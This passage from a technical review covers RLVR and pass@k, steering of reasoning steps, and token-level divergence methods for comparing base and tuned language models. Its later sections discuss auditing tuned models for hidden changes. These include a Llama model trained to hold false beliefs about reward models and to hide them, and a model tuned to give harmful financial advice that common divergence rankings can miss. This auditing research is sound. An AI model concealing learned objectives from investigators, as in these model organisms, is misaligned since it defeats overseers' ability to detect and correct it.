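Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them when the number of attempts, k, rose to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR-trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that its RLVR-trained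 version could.

Training can both raise pass@1 and lower pass@k if it raises the success rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and training raises the first to 60% but lowers the second to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 30%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61%.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. In school mathematics, the base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, even though a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

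They conclude that current RLVR makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. They leave open whether much more training would change this. However, a model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 stayed clearly above its base model at every k, so learning from another model's text can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 120 AIME problems and included RL-REPLACE, their mixture of the two models:

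| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, RL-REPLACE | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-REPLACE | 27.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 72.5% |

With the smaller model, the base and tuned versions tie at k = 256, and the mixture solves about 6 percentage points more than either. The 95% confidence interval for its lead is 0.8 to 11.0 points over the tuned model and −0.3 to 10.7 points over the base model, so the lead over the base model could be due to chance. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response gave only 61.45%, which suggests that combining them within a response matters.

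The mixture keeps more of the base model's variety. In 16 responses to a problem, it produced 9.7 different openings on average, about three times as many as the tuned model. This variety may explain its advantage, though the study doesn't establish this. Varied answers are also more likely to include a correct one by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time.

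Zhang and colleagues have two reasons for not concluding that the tuned model contributes lines of reasoning that the base model lacks. First, RL-REPLACE is a hybrid of both models, so its successes don't show what the tuned model can do alone. Second, a limited number of attempts can't reveal every solution a model might write. A base model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

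The same limit affects the strongest evidence on the other side. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others that it had solved were no longer solved, so a fall in the total number solved can hide real gains. Chance would produce some of this turnover. If the base model's success rate on a problem is 0.2%, it has a 40% chance of solving that problem at least once in another 256 attempts, with no further training. However, the paper reports that training on one subset of the problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

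*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems a model loses the ability to solve during training, as well as its final score. It argues that ordinary RLVR makes already reliable solutions more reliable, and that preserving rare solutions and discovering new ones need separate attention.

### Is choosing the right step a skill?

A model may be able to check a result or try another method but rarely do so when it would help. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the ability to carry out a reasoning step from the choice to take it. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on a reasoning model's internal states, averaged over each sentence, and obtained between 5 and 15 categories of reasoning step. For each category they learned a steering vector, a direction that makes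 the base model more likely to take that kind of step when added to its internal states.

The base model then wrote the solutions. Wherever its next token differed from the reasoning model's, the reasoning model's state determined which vector the program added. The table shows results on MATH-500 for three reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
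|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Imitation of another model | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the four trained by imitation, averaged over three sets of problems. In tests on two of the reinforcement learning pairs, choosing the category at random reduced recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and steering in random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

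Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, whereas imitation adds or changes the steps themselves. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' result for distillation. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery after imitation could also mean that their method finds poor steering vectors for those models. They also trained the vectors to predict the reasoning model's tokens, so the vectors may supply some information that the base model lacks.

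Even where steering works well, the reasoning model still has to choose the step. As described earlier, inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made the base model worse, although it can already produce the word and can often complete a check once one has begun. Choosing the right token at the right moment may therefore be a large part of the ability that training adds. On this view, training works by selection and still improves the model's skill.

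Results from Akgül and colleagues suggest that this choice requires little training. They sampled 20 solutions from a base model for each of 50 problems that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, raises the probability of tokens from correct solutions and lowers that of tokens from incorrect ones, but only where the base model is uncertain. Elsewhere, a KL penalty keeps the predictions close to the base model's. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on six sets of math problems rose from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two publicly released models trained from it by reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%. Training with ReasonMaxxer cost about $5, compared with an estimated $600 and $6,300 for those models.

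The result suggests that a base model's own successes and failures contain much of the information needed to make better choices. The method resembles a single round of reinforcement learning on saved responses, because it uses the same kind of reward and advantage as GRPO, although the paper calls it free of reinforcement learning. Some of the comparisons may also understate the other models' performance. The SimpleRL version of Qwen2.5-32B scores 6.7% on AIME 2024 here, whereas *Sparse but Critical* reports 25.5% for what appears to be the same model.

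*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a study of internal states: RLVR improves arithmetic reasoning by changing the output distribution, not by reshaping the model's internal representations of reasoning errors.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that RLVR can create a new capability even if it strengthens only existing steps. They used GRPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single-operation problems in four invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems requiring two to five operations. Success rates on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

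The paper treats a problem as beyond a model if the model's success rate on it is below about 2.3%, a limit based on 128 failed attempts. If a problem takes five steps, as in the earlier example of five choices, and the base model gets each step right 30% of the time, its success rate is 0.24%. Raising each step to 70% brings the rate to 17%, so by this definition training has made an impossible problem solvable. But the base model would still solve the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time, so a test with a large enough k would count the problem as solvable by the base model too.

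RLVR needs occasional successes to reinforce, and starting with short problems is one way to provide them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a suitable order can take a model beyond its base model's capacity.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how many attempts a fair test should allow. For long tasks, no realistic number may be enough. If a task takes 200 steps and a model can't recover from an error, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time.

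## What can be learned from reading the most divergent tokens?

Reading the tokens where two models diverge most reveals mainly formatting habits. Divergence is more useful for predicting which answers are wrong, especially when the two models make different mistakes.

### Searching for unknown changes

Standard tests of a new model version measure only what their designers thought of. Kempf and colleagues looked for differences that nobody had specified in advance between two tuned models, the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview. Their token-level method has four steps:

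1. One version answers prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Both versions score every token of the answers, and a program ranks the positions by the entropy-adjusted KL score described earlier.
3. At each of the highest-ranked positions, both versions write 20 short continuations.
4. Another language model reads the continuations and suggests how the two versions differ.

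The continuations help because a single token is often ambiguous. In an answer about a computer mouse that keeps disconnecting, both versions went on to write a section heading. The stable version wrote nearly the same heading in 18 of 20 continuations, while the preview's headings varied. Most of the other differences were in formatting, like the dollar signs and heading marks described earlier, or small changes in wording.

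Two simpler methods, which need only the finished responses, gave a broader picture. In one, a language model lists the differences between pairs of responses, and a program groups similar differences. The other compares features from a sparse autoencoder. The first method showed that the stable version tends to write continuous, narrative answers, while the preview uses more tables and headings. A direct count confirmed the difference in tables, which appeared in 13.9% of the preview's responses and 0.7% of the stable version's.

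Kempf and colleagues scored the two simpler methods for accuracy and interest, but they judged the token-level method only by reading its output. The two Gemini versions may also differ mainly in presentation, in which case the method correctly identified formatting tokens.

### Why a rare change can be missed

The prompts may never trigger the behavior that tuning changed. Kempf and colleagues tried the simpler methods on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. The assumption appeared when a user asked what to wear to a wedding, but neither method found it using 1,000 WildChat prompts. Only 57 of those prompts gave the assumption much opportunity to appear. Even with 200 responses to each of those 57, the tuned model did not assume a female user significantly more often than the original model.

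Common changes can also make serious ones harder to find. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice, the simpler methods did find that the model gave harmful advice. But this difference appeared on only 3.4% of the test prompts (17 of 500), whereas shorter answers appeared on 82.6%. In a ranking of single tokens, hundreds of harmless differences could come before the first harmful advice.

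A dangerous change can also produce little divergence. Suppose that training raises the probability of a harmful opening word from 0.0001 to 0.01, and that one harmless word has all the remaining probability. The model then starts a harmful answer 100 times as often, but KL(tuned‖base) is only 0.036, compared with 2.30 at position C in the earlier example. Dividing by the entropies narrows the gap to 0.63 against 2.93. Even if the investigator examined this position, a sample of 20 continuations from the tuned model would have only an 18% chance of including the harmful word.

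*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) points out that two models can agree on the first token, such as "Yes", and then differ in how they justify or hedge the answer. Such a difference may be spread over many tokens that each diverge only mildly, so none of them ranks near the top.

### Using the small differences

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ignore the size of the disagreement at each position and count which tokens fine-tuning promotes across ordinary text. For every token v after a text x, they calculate

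Δ(v, x) = tuned score − base score

using the scores before softmax. With the settings they recommend, a program lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. The tokens that appear most often in these lists form a fingerprint of the training. A model trained on documents about baking, for example, may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text.

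Such a change would barely affect KL divergence. If a token has a probability of one in a million, adding 3 to its score raises that probability to about 20 in a million, but the resulting KL divergence is only about 0.00004. *Diff Mining* can still detect the change if it recurs in many places.

The researchers tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and was then trained to hide them. The fingerprint included tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, and "Kotlin" matched one about that programming language. The choice of text also affected which tokens appeared. Spanish or multilingual text brought out colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

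A token such as "chocolate" suggests a topic but not what the model has learned about it. Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens against a known list of beliefs and accepted common words such as "math" and "Tech" as matches, so some matches may be coincidences. An investigator without the list would still have to question the model about each topic.

If investigators know which failure to look for, small differences can help them estimate how often it occurs. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code for comparing secret tokens. The failure was using an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. A sample of 2,000 attempts typically contained no failures, which shows only that the rate is probably below about 0.15%.

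To make the failure common enough to measure, they reversed and exaggerated the effect of the fine-tuning:

log p_α(v) = log b(v) + α [log b(v) − log t(v)] − log Z

b and t are the base and tuned models' probabilities, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the tuned model, 0 gives the base model, and positive values move further from the tuned model. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. From the token probabilities in those failures, the researchers could calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with α and extrapolate back to the tuned model. For instance, if the natural logarithm of the rate rose by 1.5 for each unit of α, the tuned model's failure rate would be about 3 in 100,000.

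The extrapolation assumes that this slope stays roughly constant. In 37 of 41 tests, the method's estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. It can estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled attempts, whereas direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. But it can't discover an unforeseen failure, because a program has to recognise the failure in order to count it.

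### Predicting wrong answers

Divergence can also help judge whether a single answer is correct. Shen and colleagues found that the 100 highest scores for disagreement with a larger reasoning model predict a small base model's wrong answers better than the small model's entropy does. Given one wrong and one correct solution, disagreement ranks them in the wrong order 23% of the time on MATH500, and entropy does so 28% of the time. On GSM8K, the figures are 15% and 18%.

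The improvement is modest considering how much stronger the second model is. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model solves over 97% of the problems in each set by itself, so comparing the two models' final answers would catch nearly all the errors. The advantage of the disagreement score is that it takes less compute, since the larger model only reads the solution instead of writing its own.

Taking the 100 highest scores also makes the result depend on the solution's length. Those 100 tokens are half of a 200-token solution, including many easy tokens, but only the top 2.5% of a 4,000-token solution. Longer solutions will therefore tend to score higher whatever their quality. This affects both measures, so it matters less when comparing them.

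### Counting divergent tokens

Li and colleagues count strong disagreements instead of averaging them. Their method, Divergent Token Confidence, has a tuned model write a solution and a smaller tuned model from the same family read it. If the JS divergence exceeds the threshold at m positions, then

confidence = 0.95 − 0.09m

with a minimum of 0.05, which it reaches at ten divergent tokens. A second version also uses c, the average probability that the writing model gave to its own tokens:

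confidence = c^(m + 4)

With four divergent tokens and c = 0.9, the first formula gives 0.59 and the second 0.43.

In MATH-500 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 97–99% with no divergent tokens to 24–29% with 11 or more, depending on the second model. The table shows how well several scores separated correct solutions from wrong ones. The AUROCs are averages calculated from the paper's results for eight writing models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, except that the last column covers the seven with a public base model:

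| Problems | Writing model's entropy | Count alone | Count combined with c | Base model's average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The count alone did better than entropy on the two easier sets and worse on the two harder ones. A likely reason is that all solutions with ten or more divergent tokens get the same confidence, so the count can't rank them, and long solutions to hard problems often have that many. The combined version did better than entropy on all four sets.

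The paper puts more weight on expected calibration error, the average gap between a method's confidence and the actual accuracy. This was 13.0 percentage points for the count and 32.7 to 42.4 for standard scores that use the writing model's probabilities. However, the researchers calculated it on samples with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, where a method that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have an expected calibration error of zero.

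The balancing also makes reasonable scores look overconfident. Qwen3-14B solved 86.5% of the MATH-500 problems, and its average token probability had a calibration error of 40.6 points on the balanced sample. An average confidence of about 0.91 would produce that error, yet would be only about 4 points too high for the full set of problems. Much of the count's advantage in calibration may therefore come from how the researchers built the samples. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of correct answers, so it gives a fairer comparison.

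For closed models, the program counts the disagreements between two outside models, as in the DeepSeek-V3.2 test described earlier. This assumes that the count relates to accuracy in roughly the same way across different pairs of models. In that test, the count had an average AUROC of 0.73 over four sets of contest problems.

DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence was a better way to rank its solutions than the count of divergent tokens. When the prompt asked for a confidence figure with each answer, those figures had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the count on the same solutions. But asking for confidence also lowered average accuracy from 57.5% to 51.5%, whereas counting divergent tokens doesn't change the solutions.

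### When divergence adds to entropy

A model's own entropy can't reveal an error that the model is confident about, but a second model can if it doesn't share the error. In an example from Gorbett and Jana's *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), Llama 3 8B wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives that year a low probability. They measure this disagreement by calculating the second model's perplexity on the first model's answer.

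On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the second model's perplexity predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the writing model's entropy. The capability gap between the two models made no clear difference, so a different model of similar ability can be enough. Where entropy already works well, a second model may add nothing. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity.

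A base model and its tuned version share the same pretraining and probably many of the same confident mistakes, so they are much less independent of each other than Llama and Qwen are. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) makes a similar point about testing AI-written software. Agreement between models is weak evidence that the code is correct, because the models share training data, but disagreement is a strong reason to check it.

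The last column of the table uses the average probability that the base model gave to the tokens of the tuned model's solution. This measure was no better than guessing on MATH-500 and worse than the tuned model's entropy on all four sets. Counting only the tokens where the two models strongly disagree might work better, because those tokens have little effect on an average that includes hundreds of easy ones.

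Entropy can also be a better guide than KL divergence to where a base model needs help. Shen and colleagues had a larger reasoning model supply about 8% of a small base model's tokens. Average accuracy was 65.8% when they chose the positions by the base model's entropy, and 55.4% when they chose about the same share by KL(base‖tuned). Some of the strongest disagreements may be about wording, where a token from the larger model makes no difference to the answer.
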